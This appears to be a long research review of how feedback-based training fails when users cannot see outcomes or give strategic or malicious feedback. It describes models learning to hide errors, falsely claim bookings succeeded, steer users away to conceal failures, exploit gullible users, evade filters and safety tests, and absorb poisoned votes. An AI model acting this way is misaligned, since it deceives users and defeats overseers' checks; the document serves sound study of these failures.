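*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, including Dragan, 2024) analyzes what RLHF does when raters cannot see everything. In one example, a ChatGPT user gives a thumbs-up without seeing the web pages the chatbot has read.

In their model, a rater sees part of an episode, such as a log file, and forms a belief about the rest. She then chooses between episodes by how good she believes each one was. Let G be an episode's real value and G_obs the value she expects from what she saw. She may overestimate the episode by an amount E⁺ or underestimate it by an amount E⁻, so

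G_obs − G = E⁺ − E⁻

For any one episode, at least one of these errors is zero. Given enough comparisons, the reward model learns G_obs, so training favours the policy with the highest average G_obs, which need not have the highest average G. Lang and colleagues define two ways in which a policy can then go wrong, each relative to a reference policy:

- Deceptive inflation means that the policy looks better than the reference and the rater overestimates it by more on average.
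- Overjustification means that the policy is really worse than the reference and the rater underestimates it by less on average.

They prove that deceptive inflation, overjustification or both must occur if the policy that looks best is not really the best and the best policy does not look best. The policy that looks best has a higher average G_obs than the truly best one but a lower average G, so its average G_obs − G is larger. By the equation, it must have either a higher average E⁺, which is deceptive inflation, or a lower average E⁻, which is overjustification. If a success is worth 1 and the chance of a yes stands for how good a delivery looks, the woman's average overestimate is 0.06 with policy A and 0.24 with policy B.

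Deceptive inflation can occur, for example, when an assistant is asked to install two programs and a rater judges its work from a log. The assistant can add an instruction that hides error messages. If the log shows nothing about the second program, the rater can't tell whether the assistant skipped it or tried, failed and hid the error. A trusting rater thinks a hidden error is unlikely, so she rates this log higher than one with a visible error, and the assistant learns through training to hide errors.

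A suspicious rater can cause overjustification, in which an assistant learns to show that it did the task even when doing so makes the result worse. For example, a successful installation normally leaves no message, so the rater assumes that the assistant did nothing. The assistant then learns to produce a long log that the rater would rather not have. A robot arm might learn to tilt every cup towards a doubtful user's face to show her the pill inside, which takes longer and risks a spill.

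The proof assumes that comparisons are unlimited and that the same events always produce the same observations. It also assumes that the rater does not know the policy and chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula, using her beliefs about each episode. If she knew exactly how the machine behaved and reasoned perfectly, the average apparent value would equal the average real value. A paid rater who sees a different chatbot every week is far from knowing this, but someone who lives with a robot arm may get closer. After finding three cups without tablets, the woman would probably look inside before answering, and b would fall again, though this protects her only from failures she eventually discovers.

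### Raters who approved more wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how models change when they are trained on people's judgments. They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, each with about 7 billion parameters. People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. All of them earned more for correct judgments.

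For the questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's careful judgments of similar answers and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask two chatbots their own questions and pick the better reply. For programming, they rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people usually judged programs by writing a few simple tests.

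| | Questions, careful judgments | Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | Programs, two simple tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval after training | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Wrong outputs approved before | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong outputs approved after | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

Approval rose substantially with training, while correctness hardly improved. Wen and colleagues directly measured an increase in b, the share of wrong outputs that people approve. They calculated b only for items that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which items it got wrong does not explain the increase.

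Carelessness doesn't explain it either. Evaluators used the full three minutes on answers from both versions, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds versus 540). Depending on the experiment, 71 to 90 percent of them made more mistakes with the trained model.

The model's arguments for wrong answers became more consistent, and the evidence it invented became more convincing. Its wrong programs became harder to read, so people relied more on tests. The programs often passed every test an evaluator wrote, even though those tests were not used in training. When Wen and colleagues trained on correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often.

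The tasks were hard to judge in the time allowed. Even before training, people accepted more than 40 percent of wrong answers when there were only two options. A woman reaching for a cup can check the result more easily, and she needs the cup. The study is better evidence about requests that users can't quickly check, such as asking a robot to sort a week's tablets correctly.

### A booking assistant and its simulated users

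Wen and colleagues' evaluators judged answers to other people's questions. Williams and colleagues studied feedback from the users who made the requests, but simulated those users with language models. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chatbot with safety training, and in most settings used the same model to play the user and rate each reply from 1 to 10.

In each round of training, the researchers ranked the conversations by rating. They treated the top sixteenth as having a thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth a thumbs-down, so a batch of 160 conversations gave 10 of each. They trained the chatbot on these with KTO, which needs only a label of good or bad, and used the new version to produce the next batch. A single round can only favour replies that the current version sometimes gives, but over many rounds, small differences in what users like can add up to behaviour that the original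 model almost never showed.

One of the four settings closely resembles a robot doing a job out of sight. A user asks an assistant to book something, such as three tickets for a musical, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Simulated users tended to rate the assistant poorly when it mentioned the error. After training, the assistant often claimed that the booking had succeeded. At other times it tried to talk the user out of going, or kept asking for details as if it had not yet tried to book.

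The booking tool consistently failed, so the assistant could increase its approval only by making failure more acceptable to the user. In the terms of the medicine-cup example, the success rate stayed at about zero while b rose.

In the other settings, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful habits when people discussed problems such as gambling, to leave out the drawbacks of bad decisions when it advised on risky choices, and to agree with extreme opinions when it answered political questions. These changes appeared within a few rounds. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters behaved similarly. A simpler method that only imitated the best-rated conversations gave similar results, though more slowly and less reliably.

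### When only a few users are susceptible

Most people would presumably not reward a chatbot for telling them to keep gambling, so Williams and colleagues divided the users in the therapy-like setting into two groups. "Gameable" users gave high ratings to replies that encouraged their harmful habits, and the others did not. The chatbot also received a short description of each user, which portrayed gameable users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot.

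When only 2 percent of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage those users' harmful habits while giving the rest appropriate advice. The other 98 percent did little to prevent this because the chatbot could tell the two groups apart. If it had to treat everyone alike, a harmful reply would increase its total reward only if the gain with each gameable user was more than 49 times the loss with each of the others. When it can recognise the gameable users, any gain with them is enough.

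The chatbot could tell gameable users from others even when their descriptions didn't mention gullibility. In one version with equal numbers of each, the descriptions differed only in that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the chatbot learned to use the colour. In another, the opening messages were identical, so it had to work out from the conversation which kind of user it was talking to. In that version it behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with gameable users and 20 percent of conversations with the others.

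A care-home robot that recognises its residents could do something similar. If one resident in 50 always accepts a cup he can barely reach, the robot might learn to leave the cup there only for him. Even if it failed him every time, the home's average success rate would fall by no more than two percentage points. His yeses would also look the same as if he preferred the cup there. Nobody has shown this happening with a robot.

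### Fixes that backfired

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harmful behaviour by adding standard safety examples to each round of training. This helped little, even when the examples made up three-quarters of the data. It did improve the chatbot's scores on some safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence. Tests for flattery and toxic language often failed to detect the harmful models. When 2 percent of users were gameable, the scores were the same as before training.

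They also had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. This often reduced the harm, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the therapy-like and political settings, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the chatbot could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

In the booking setting, filtering stopped the assistant from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to steer people away from booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter often let this through, although its instructions explained that the user couldn't see the tool's errors and that hiding them was deceptive. This may be worse for the user, who would eventually discover a false booking but not that the assistant had talked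 her out of a trip to hide an error.

The researchers also asked one chatbot to write out its reasoning before replying. It nearly always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good. A developer who reads such reasoning to check whether the machine is trying to win approval could therefore be misled. Written reasoning also may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

### The objection that the users were simulated

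Language models played all the users, and a simulated user may accept a false booking more readily than a person would. The researchers also chose situations where they expected trouble. They concede that a booking tool that always fails is unrealistic, as is a setting in which harmful choices lead to good experiences.

Williams and colleagues reply that repeated trials with real people would be very expensive and, in these settings, possibly unethical. They cite Wen and colleagues' study as evidence that real people can be misled similarly. They also argue that paid raters should be harder to exploit than users, because a model normally has no information about the rater, whereas users reveal a lot about themselves in conversation. Their argument requires only that a small minority of users respond like the simulated ones.

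This is a good reply to the claim that such behaviour could never arise, which is all the researchers set out to refute, but it does not show how often the behaviour would arise. The conversations also ended after one or two exchanges, so no simulated traveller could discover at the airport that they had no ticket and come back to complain. Such complaints would lower the reward for lying if the developer could link them to the original conversation. For the same reason, ratings given in hindsight produced a more honest shopping adviser in RLHS.

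### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports a related problem in a product that people were already using. On 25 April 2025, the company completed an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, encouraged their doubts and anger, and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter OpenAI statement, gives the number of weekly ChatGPT users as 500 million.

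The update made several changes, including adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It said that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. OpenAI did not report the effect of each change separately, so the episode doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from the added reward.

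It does show how a developer can miss the problem. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the automated tests generally looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. OpenAI says it measures such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A test like this can't reveal that approval has become a worse guide to quality, for the same reason that the woman's yes-rate can't reveal the trouble with policy B.

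Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a condition for when this kind of training makes a behaviour more common. Suppose a chatbot currently agrees with a user's false belief in a share p of its replies. If training maximises reward with a KL penalty, the share changes by

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z

Here m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over replies that agree, m₀ is the same average over replies that don't, and Z is the average over all replies. When optimisation is weak, the condition is that agreeing replies earn more reward on average than the others. The behaviour changes most when p is near one half, and hardly at all in a model that almost never or almost always agrees. In the paper's experiments, rewards that favoured agreement were common and shifted the models' behaviour in every configuration tested.

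Sycophancy may have sources other than approval. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models at different stages of training. The tendency to drop a stated answer when a user objects was largely absent after the first stage, in which models learn to predict text, but present in all the later versions. The later stages include imitating written examples as well as training on preferences. The study also found a second kind of sycophancy with a different origin.

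### A robot that opened the wrong drawer

The closest 2026 robot experiment used a reward model in place of a person. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of several. Robometer, a reward model for robots, estimated the probability of success from eight frames of each attempt.

Training on these estimates raised the success rate by 10.2 points, from 17.2 percent. It also raised the share of attempts in which the robot opened the upper drawer instead by 10.9 points, from 14.1 percent. Training on the simulator's own record of success raised the success rate by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6 points, which was within the margin of error.

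They then ran the policies on a real Franka arm without further training, with 120 attempts in each condition. "Corrected Robometer" in the table is a remedy the researchers devised.

| | Opened the right drawer | Failed by opening the wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the simulator's record | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Trained on corrected Robometer | 18.3% | 10.8% |

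Wrong-drawer failures differed by 14.2 points between Robometer training and training on the simulator's record, but with so few attempts the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 25 points. A developer who tracked only the success rate would have seen an improvement and might have looked no further.

Robometer's overall accuracy also hid the problem. Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85 percent of the time, but above a randomly chosen wrong-drawer failure only 54 percent of the time. In most of the other failures, the robot made little progress, and these were easy to recognise. Opening the wrong drawer looked like progress, so those attempts scored well above the average attempt.

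Luo and colleagues explain the result with a rule close to Shapira and colleagues' condition: an outcome becomes more common when its average reward is higher than that of the outcomes it can replace. In the drawer task, wrong-drawer attempts increased even though they scored no higher than successes, because they could replace failures that scored very low. The researchers also used the rule to predict, before training, which of three arrangements would cause trouble in a task where the robot had to stack a particular cube. The share of attempts that stacked the wrong cube rose from 20 to 69 percent in that arrangement and did not rise in the other two.

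In the earlier example, the woman accepted 95 percent of cups left by the lamp but only 17 percent of other failures. She says yes to 82 percent of all deliveries, so under the rule, cups by the lamp will become more common if the developer imitates only affirmed episodes. After two rounds that reproduce the affirmed episodes exactly, success rises from 80 to 95 percent and cups by the lamp from 3.3 to 4.0 percent, while all other failures fall to 0.6 percent. The arm is much better, but b, the share of its failures that she accepts, has risen from 0.30 to 0.84.

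The outcome is worse if the lamp is easier to reach than the near edge and training can replace successful deliveries with cups left by the lamp. An arm that left every cup by the lamp would get a yes 95 percent of the time without ever doing the task, compared with 82 percent for policy A.

### From chatbots to robots

The evidence is strongest for language models. Real people approved more wrong answers after RLHF, and the goodbyes from Meta's model and the GPT-4o update show that training on users' reactions can distort how a working product behaves. The evidence that models lie about having completed tasks and target susceptible users comes from simulated users.

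The 2017 robot case used human judges but a simulated hand. The drawer experiment used a real arm, but the researchers trained its policies in simulation and used a model as the judge. None of these studies trained a physical robot on its own user's affirmations and then measured whether the user accepted more of its failures. The conclusion that users would do so is an inference from cases that differ in part.

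The robot's user has some advantages. She knows which drawer she asked for, so she would probably have rejected the attempts that Robometer scored highly. A machine trained on one person's answers also has far fewer chances to find behaviour that happens to please its user than a chatbot with millions of users.

The risk is greater when a robot works out of sight and reports back in words. A home robot that says it has locked the front door is much like the booking assistant. If the language model that writes its reports is trained on the user's thanks, a false report that the door is locked may get a yes as often as a true one, and more often than an admission that the lock jammed.

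### Remedies

A developer can show the user more of what happened, as the 2017 researchers did with their white lines. For the medicine cup, the user could see a photograph of the inside of the cup before the arm asks "Is that right?" The photograph should come from a camera with a fixed view. If the policy can choose the evidence, training may favour misleading selections, like the passages that Wen and colleagues' model quoted in support of wrong answers. Checking extra evidence also takes the user's time, and the robot may be slower if the user wants proof of everything.

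When the user can't be shown more of what the machine does, the developer can try to model what she believes. Lang and colleagues tested this in four small software examples with simulated feedback. Standard RLHF found the best policy in none of them. A version that took the rater's beliefs into account found it in three, one of them partly by luck. In the fourth, the feedback was consistent with more than one goal the rater might have had. The method also needed an exact description of the rater's beliefs, which nobody has for a real user.

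Limiting optimisation is easier. The developer can use a stronger KL penalty, run fewer rounds of training or give the user's yes less weight than other rewards. This reduces both the damage and the improvement from honest yeses. It may not help much, since harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in Williams and colleagues' experiments. In one of Luo and colleagues' drawer experiments, wrong-drawer failures had increased by the first checkpoint they evaluated. The policies trained on Robometer also moved about as far from the original as policies trained on harmless rewards, so a developer can't tell from the size of a change whether it is bad.

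A more precise approach changes the reward for the particular behaviour. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty on agreement that stops sycophancy from increasing, while keeping the trained policy as close as possible to what it would have been without the penalty. Luo and colleagues had Robometer score each attempt again on images altered to put every object the instruction did not name back in its original place. In these images, an attempt that opened only the upper drawer seemed to have achieved nothing. Both methods require the developer to know which behaviour to look for, or at least which objects should not have moved.

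Luo and colleagues' rule can help find such behaviour before training begins. A carer could sort a sample of the arm's current failures by kind, and the developer could compare the woman's yes-rate for each kind with her overall yes-rate. Cups by the lamp would stand out in this comparison. The check correctly predicted the outcome in all nine studies where Luo and colleagues used it, but it can't detect a failure that the current policy never produces.

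For those, someone has to check affirmed episodes after each update. About 7 percent of policy A's yeses are false, compared with 27 percent of B's. A carer who checked 50 affirmed deliveries from each would find about 4 failures with A and 13 with B, a difference that is not visible in the yes-rates alone. A machine that updates after every answer, as X2T does, leaves no time to do this check between versions.

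The carer also needs to see more than the woman does. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who check only a few outputs can be misled as their evaluators were, and a carer who glances at the cup from the doorway would miss the same absent tablet. At least some of the carer's verdicts should be kept out of the training data. In the booking experiment, the filter selected the conversations the assistant trained on, and the assistant learned a behaviour that the filter often missed.

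## Users who affirm for reasons of their own

A user can also mislead a machine deliberately. Feedback is strategic when a person chooses it for its effect on the machine or the situation, rather than to report what happened. A person who says yes out of courtesy is not giving strategic feedback, nor is a teacher who praises effort out of habit.

### Four reasons to misreport

Some users say yes to end the questioning. The woman with the medicine cup knows that saying no will lead to another attempt and another "Is that right?" If her sister is due in ten minutes, she may say yes even though she can't reach the cup.

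Others withhold praise to push the machine further. Suppose a robot feeds a man, and 80 percent of its spoonfuls stop where he can eat comfortably, but only 4 percent stop where he likes best. If he affirms only the best ones, a developer who trains the robot to imitate affirmed spoonfuls gets 40 examples out of 1,000, rather than the 800 he would have provided by affirming every comfortable one. Those 40 show precisely what he wants, so his strictness may help the robot learn. But if the robot never reaches his favourite spot, every label is 0 and it learns nothing.

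People who share a machine may exaggerate their feedback to make it behave more as they prefer. A care-home resident who finds the robot slightly too close may complain as if it had nearly hit her. Some people also give false labels out of mischief or malice, like a visiting grandson who says "perfect" whenever his grandmother's robot drops a spoon.

If every robot trains only on feedback from its own home, the woman and the man affect only their own machines, and the grandson affects only his grandmother's. People have a reason to exaggerate only when they share a model with others. But if the developer pools labels from many homes, all four kinds of false label, including the yes from the woman who only wanted some peace, can affect strangers' robots.

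The best evidence that people give feedback strategically comes from recommendation systems. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 750 people listened to songs on a custom music player. After a warm-up session, each participant read one of three descriptions of how the software learned people's taste. Participants told that it mainly used likes and dislikes pressed those buttons 1.9 times as often as those told that it mainly used listening time. The researchers also told half the participants that they would get personal recommendations at the end, and this half behaved differently from the rest on almost every measure.

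Nearly half the participants said they did similar things on real platforms. Some ignored content they liked to keep the platform from recommending too much of it, which is a form of withheld praise. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) describes TikTok users who also try to influence what other people see, to resist the suppression of marginalised identities. So people who use feedback to change a shared system are not always selfish or malicious.

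### Why exaggeration pays

Suppose three care-home residents share a robot and want it to stop 40, 50 and 90 cm away from them. The robot asks each resident for a distance and uses the mean, which is 60 cm if they all answer truthfully. If Rosa, who wants 90 cm, reports 180 instead, the mean becomes (40 + 50 + 180)/3 = 90 cm. She gets the distance she wants, but the robot stops 50 and 40 cm too far away for the other two.

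Averaging rewards exaggeration because every report, however extreme, moves the mean. If the other residents notice this and the machine accepts anything from 0 to 200 cm, the three will end up reporting 0, 0 and 200. None of them can do better by changing her report. The robot stops at 67 cm, close to the honest mean of 60 cm, but nobody could work out from the log that the residents wanted 40, 50 and 90.

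The median, the middle of the three reports, stays at 50 whether Rosa says 90 or 180. She could move it only by reporting less than 50, which would bring the robot closer. If each resident prefers distances nearer her ideal, none can gain by misreporting, whatever the others say. Such a rule is called strategyproof.

The median resists exaggeration because it doesn't depend on how far Rosa's wish is from the others'. If she wanted 300 cm, the robot would still stop at 50 cm. The median can be better overall, since the residents' distances from their ideals add up to 50 cm under the median and 60 cm under the mean of their honest answers. But Rosa bears 40 of those 50 cm, and if she wants more room because the robot might catch her oxygen tube, the median fails to account for a safety need.

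Majority voting on yes-or-no questions can produce the same result as a median. If the robot asks "Should I stop further away?" at 45 cm, two residents say yes, and at 55 cm only Rosa does, so the vote settles on 50 cm. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general result for preferences that a weighted sum of known features can describe. If a system counts only which option each person prefers in each choice and decides by vote, nobody gains by exaggerating how strongly she feels.

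A yes has an advantage over a rating from 1 to 10 because a user cannot inflate it, but she can still say it more often. If Rosa answers ten times as often as each of the other users and training weights all answers equally, she has ten times as much influence as each of them. The developer would have to limit each person's total weight, not just the size of each answer.

### What strategyproof rules cost

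The problem is harder when a machine must trade off several qualities. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) analyses RLHF with k labelers, each of whom compares pairs of outputs and may answer as if she had different preferences. The paper gives proofs but no experiments.

One of their examples has two labelers and two possible actions. Suppose the labelers are residents, one of whom cares only about speed and the other only about quiet. A gentle setting scores 0.5 for speed and 0.5 for quiet, and a fast setting scores 0.75 for speed and 0 for quiet. If both residents answer honestly, the gentle setting totals 1 and the fast one 0.75, so the machine chooses the gentle one.

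The resident who likes speed now answers as if she also hated quiet. Her reported value for the gentle setting falls from 0.5 to 0, which cuts that setting's total to 0.5, and the machine switches to the fast setting. She gains 0.25 and her neighbour loses 0.5. She lied about quiet, which she doesn't care about, so a developer who looked only for inflated claims about speed would miss it. In the worst case that Kleine Buening and colleagues construct, one strategic labeler out of k reduces the group's benefit almost to zero.

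Requiring a strategyproof method also has a serious drawback, because without further assumptions, the most any such method can guarantee is 1/k of the greatest possible total benefit. The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory. Roughly, if a voting rule can produce three or more outcomes and no voter can gain by lying, the rule must always follow one particular voter.

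Suppose each of ten residents has a favourite setting that is worth 1 to that resident and nothing to the others, and a compromise is worth 0.99 to everyone. The compromise is worth 9.9 in total. A rule that follows one resident picks her favourite, which is worth 1 in total, even if the resident is chosen at random.

The median avoids this result for stopping distances because the distances lie on a line and each person prefers those closer to their ideal. Kleine Buening and colleagues make a comparable assumption for machines with many features, namely that the policy can set each feature independently. Their method estimates how much each labeler values each feature and takes the median of those values for each feature. It then chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable medians that fit the data.

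This is only approximately strategyproof, because errors in the estimates can give a labeler some reason to lie. The upper bound on her gain shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons she judges, so four times as many comparisons halve it. With enough labelers and data, the policy approaches the best one for the group. But the assumption often fails for real robots. An arm that moves faster usually makes more noise, and in the two-resident example no setting offers both a speed of 0.75 and a quietness of 0.5.

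Wojtowicz and colleagues also consider random dictatorship, in which the system picks one person at random and follows her wishes. Each person's report matters only if the system picks her, so she does best by reporting truthfully. In the care home, the robot would stop at 40, 50 or 90 cm with equal probability. The average distance would be 60 cm, the same as the mean of honest reports, but Rosa would find the robot too close two times out of three.

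Developers could also pay people for honest feedback. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes payment schemes that encourage truthful answers to subjective questions even when nobody can check the answers. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) aims to give truthful workers more influence or pay over time. These schemes suit hired raters better than a user who has asked for her medicine. Kleine Buening and colleagues also think payments are often impractical.

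### Separating helpers from trolls

Some users want the machine to learn something wrong, rather than to get a better result for themselves. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) studies how a public chatbot could learn from users when some are trolls. Its test, SafetyMix, uses 200 examples, about ten per user, to train a classifier to recognise unsafe messages. The messages came from paid workers, and the researchers added the trolls' false labels artificially. Half the users were helpers who labelled everything correctly.

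The tested filters train a model on part of the data and compare its predictions with the labels in the rest. A filter can drop individual labels that differ from the predictions, all the data from users whose labels differ too often, or both. The table gives the classifier's error rates on clean data for three kinds of troll. With helpers only and no filter, the error rate was 4 percent.

| | Trolls reverse 80% of labels | Trolls mark everything safe | Trolls send only hard unsafe messages, marked safe |
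|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 31% | 21% | 21% |
| Drop suspicious labels | 19% | 20% | 31% |
| Drop suspicious users | 23% | 20% | 38% |
| Drop both | 12% | 10% | 28% |
| Perfect filter | 8% | 6% | 5% |

A user's whole record contains more evidence than a single label. If the model is right 80 percent of the time, it will disagree with 20 percent of a helper's labels and 68 percent of the labels from a troll who reverses four in five. A filter that judges each label separately would therefore discard 20 percent of the helper's labels and keep 32 percent of the troll's. Rejecting every user with five or more disagreements in ten labels would catch 94 percent of these trolls and lose 3 percent of helpers. In the first column, dropping whole users still did worse than dropping single labels, because it also discards the labels that part-time trolls get right.

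Someone who approves everything to avoid more questions produces the same labels as the trolls who mark everything safe, and dropping both users and labels halved the error in that case. The last column is more worrying because all three filters did worse than no filter when trolls approved only bad messages that are hard to recognise. A home user who falsely affirms only plausible-looking failures might be equally hard to catch.

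These filters are also built on the assumption that everyone should give the same answer. That is reasonable for unsafe messages but not for stopping distances, where Rosa's honest labels would differ from the predictions of a model trained mostly on her neighbours' labels. If a developer removed her as a troll, the remaining data would come from the residents the robot already suits. This could easily harm disabled users with unusual needs.

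Ju and colleagues also tested 527 messages that the public had sent to Meta's BlenderBot 3 chatbot. Considering a person's other messages again helped identify the bad ones. However, this test measured the quality of what people wrote, not whether their feedback was honest.

### Planting false content in a shared model

People who use a public chatbot normally can't edit its training data, but they can write prompts and vote on the replies. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether one such person could plant false content in a model that everyone uses. They trained small open models on a mix of simulated malicious votes and ordinary feedback, mainly using KTO.

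When malicious votes made up a tenth of the data, the model chose a false claim about an invented animal in 51 to 65 percent of two-choice questions, up from 5 percent. For false financial news, the figure rose from 34 to 81 percent. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a developer relying on such tests would not detect the manipulation.

The attack's success depended mainly on the number of malicious votes, not their share of the data. False news still won 73 percent of the time when honest examples outnumbered malicious ones by 100 to 1. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the malicious votes all push in one direction, while most honest feedback concerns other subjects and does little to cancel them.

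The effect was much weaker when the models answered in their own words. At moderate volumes of malicious feedback, they went back to their original answers about the invented animal and the news. In one preliminary test, false content appeared in only 16 percent of answers even though half of 10,000 examples were malicious. Insecure coding habits spread more easily and appeared in 60 percent of open-ended answers. The researchers could not test any safeguards that commercial systems may have.

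When errors are less targeted, it seems to take a larger share of bad labels to weaken the reward signal. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, found that between a sixth and a third of labels had to be corrupted before the signal halved. Standard accuracy hardly changed in that study either.

A robot is probably harder to attack this way, because it produces episodes slowly and one household would struggle to supply hundreds of consistent false labels unnoticed. But if the number of false labels matters more than their share, a large pool of honest users protects a shared model less than expected. Limiting the number of labels per account would help more, at least until an attacker opens more accounts.

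### Removing one user's influence

In *Who Taught the Robot That?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) show why deleting a malicious user's data is often not enough when a robot keeps learning from several people. They studied corrections, in which users change the robot's movement, not affirmations.

The experiments used two simulated robots, one that carries an object through a gap in a wall and one that places an object on a shelf. Three scripted users took turns, with four sessions each. In the wall task, user A preferred the lower gap, B and C preferred the upper one, and C also wanted slower movement. In each session, a user watched ten episodes and corrected the robot when it did something unwanted. The robot then retrained on a mixture of new corrections, earlier corrections and its original demonstrations.

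Pathak and Krishna reran the whole deployment without one user and used the resulting policy as the standard for what removing that user should achieve. This policy differs from one trained on everyone else's existing data, because without that user the robot would have behaved differently and the other users would have corrected different things. Nobody can run this comparison with real people, who would have to repeat weeks of corrections.

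Training is partly random, so even two reruns without A give slightly different policies. Pathak and Krishna call the typical difference the noise floor. In the wall task, when users corrected the robot by taking full control, deleting one user's data and retraining on the rest in a single pass produced a policy 1.30 noise floors from the yardstick. Repeating the remaining sessions in their original order produced one 0.91 noise floors away, which is within the difference expected from chance.

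The single pass failed mainly because it lost the order of training. The error was still 1.30 when every user corrected the same original robot, so no user's corrections could depend on another's. Shuffling the remaining sessions also gave worse results.

Removal was harder when users only nudged the robot, because each recorded correction then contained part of the robot's own action. Suppose A has taught the robot to move down at 4 cm per second, and B wants it to move up at 4. If B's nudge counts for 30 percent, the recorded velocity is 0.7 × (−4) + 0.3 × 4 = −1.6 cm per second. Deleting A's data leaves this correction from B in the log, even though it still moves the robot down.

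With nudges of this strength, repeating the sessions in order gave a result 1.50 noise floors from the yardstick in the wall task and 1.69 in the shelf task. Recalculating the corrections from what each user actually wanted did not eliminate this difference, because user A had also changed which situations the other users saw. None of the methods tested fully removed A's influence.

Continuing to train without a harmful user removed some habits. In the wall task, the robot soon stopped putting objects outside the target area, since everyone else corrected this. The harmful user's preferred gap persisted more when all the other users preferred the other gap. The robot used it 66 percentage points more often than the yardstick policy at first and still 10 points more after eight further rounds, because that user's old corrections remained in the stored training data. Deleting them as well reduced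 the excess to 1 point.

Finding the person responsible can also be difficult. The log made it possible to identify one clearly harmful user among three in 85 to 95 percent of runs. But with six users who merely had different tastes, removing each one in turn was no better than counting corrections for ranking their influence.

The scripted users were perfectly consistent and the policies were small, so real deployments may behave differently. An affirmed episode consists entirely of the robot's own actions, so it probably carries earlier users' influence much as a nudge does, but Pathak and Krishna did not test this. At a minimum, a developer who may have to remove a user needs to store the order and random settings of each update. That log also contains the user's data, so the developer should delete it after the removal.

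### Personal models and shared ones

A developer can avoid many of these problems by giving each user her own model. Rosa then gets her 90 cm without exaggerating, her neighbours keep their 40 and 50 cm, and a stranger's false votes affect none of them. With one user, the 1/k limit on strategyproof methods is 1, so honesty and good performance no longer conflict. The developer can remove a user by deleting her model.

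The main drawback is how little data one user supplies. A user who answers ten requests a day provides 3,650 labels a year and would need nearly 13 years to match the 46,573 instructions in the CerealBar experiment. Grouping similar users, as Kim and colleagues did, is a compromise, but one person's exaggeration has more effect in a small group. If one person overstates her preferred distance by 90 cm, the mean moves by 3 cm among 30 users and by 15 cm among six.

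Personal models also don't correct for users who say yes to end the questioning or who withhold praise. They may even encourage users to give feedback strategically, because each user's feedback has its full effect on her own machine. In the experiment by Cen and colleagues, participants changed their behaviour when they expected personal recommendations.

It is sensible for robots to share skills across users and keep preferences personal. A shared policy can learn to grasp cups from demonstrations and audited episodes, while each user's answers adjust only where her own robot puts the cups down. ASHA already separates the arm's skills from one user's gaze this way.

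The personal parts must also work independently of one another. Pathak and Krishna gave each user a small add-on network but trained each one while the others were active. The networks learned to work together, so deleting one user's network cut success on the shelf task from 76 to 2 percent.

Even a personal robot has to identify who is speaking. If a grandson says "perfect" to his grandmother's robot, his praise could do more damage to her personal model than to a shared one, because the personal model has no labels from other homes to outweigh it.
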